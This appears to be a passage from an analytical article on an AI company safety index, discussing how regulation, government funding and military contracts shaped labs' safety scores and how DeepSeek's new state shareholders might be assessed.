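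Binding law seems to work better, at least for what it specifically requires. Five American companies published or expanded their frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' scores largely to Chinese regulation, and they did relatively well on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− in that category, ahead of Meta and xAI, but an F for assessing severe risks, which Chinese law covers much less thoroughly. Mistral's last place shows that being based in a strictly regulated region isn't enough when a law's main enforcement powers haven't yet taken effect.

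Funding probably had a clearer effect on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships. Government contracts gave them a reason to, although national loyalty and fear of losing to China may also have motivated them. Anthropic still refused two uses that the Pentagon wanted, at the risk of losing far more than the contract was worth.

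The next index will probably be the first to grade DeepSeek since it gained state shareholders. A higher score would be only weak evidence that those shareholders had made DeepSeek safer, because the company has also published its first safety policy and its models have become more capable. A better test would be whether the National AI Industry Investment Fund makes safety testing a condition of future investments, and whether the labs it funds then do more on safety than similar labs it doesn't fund.
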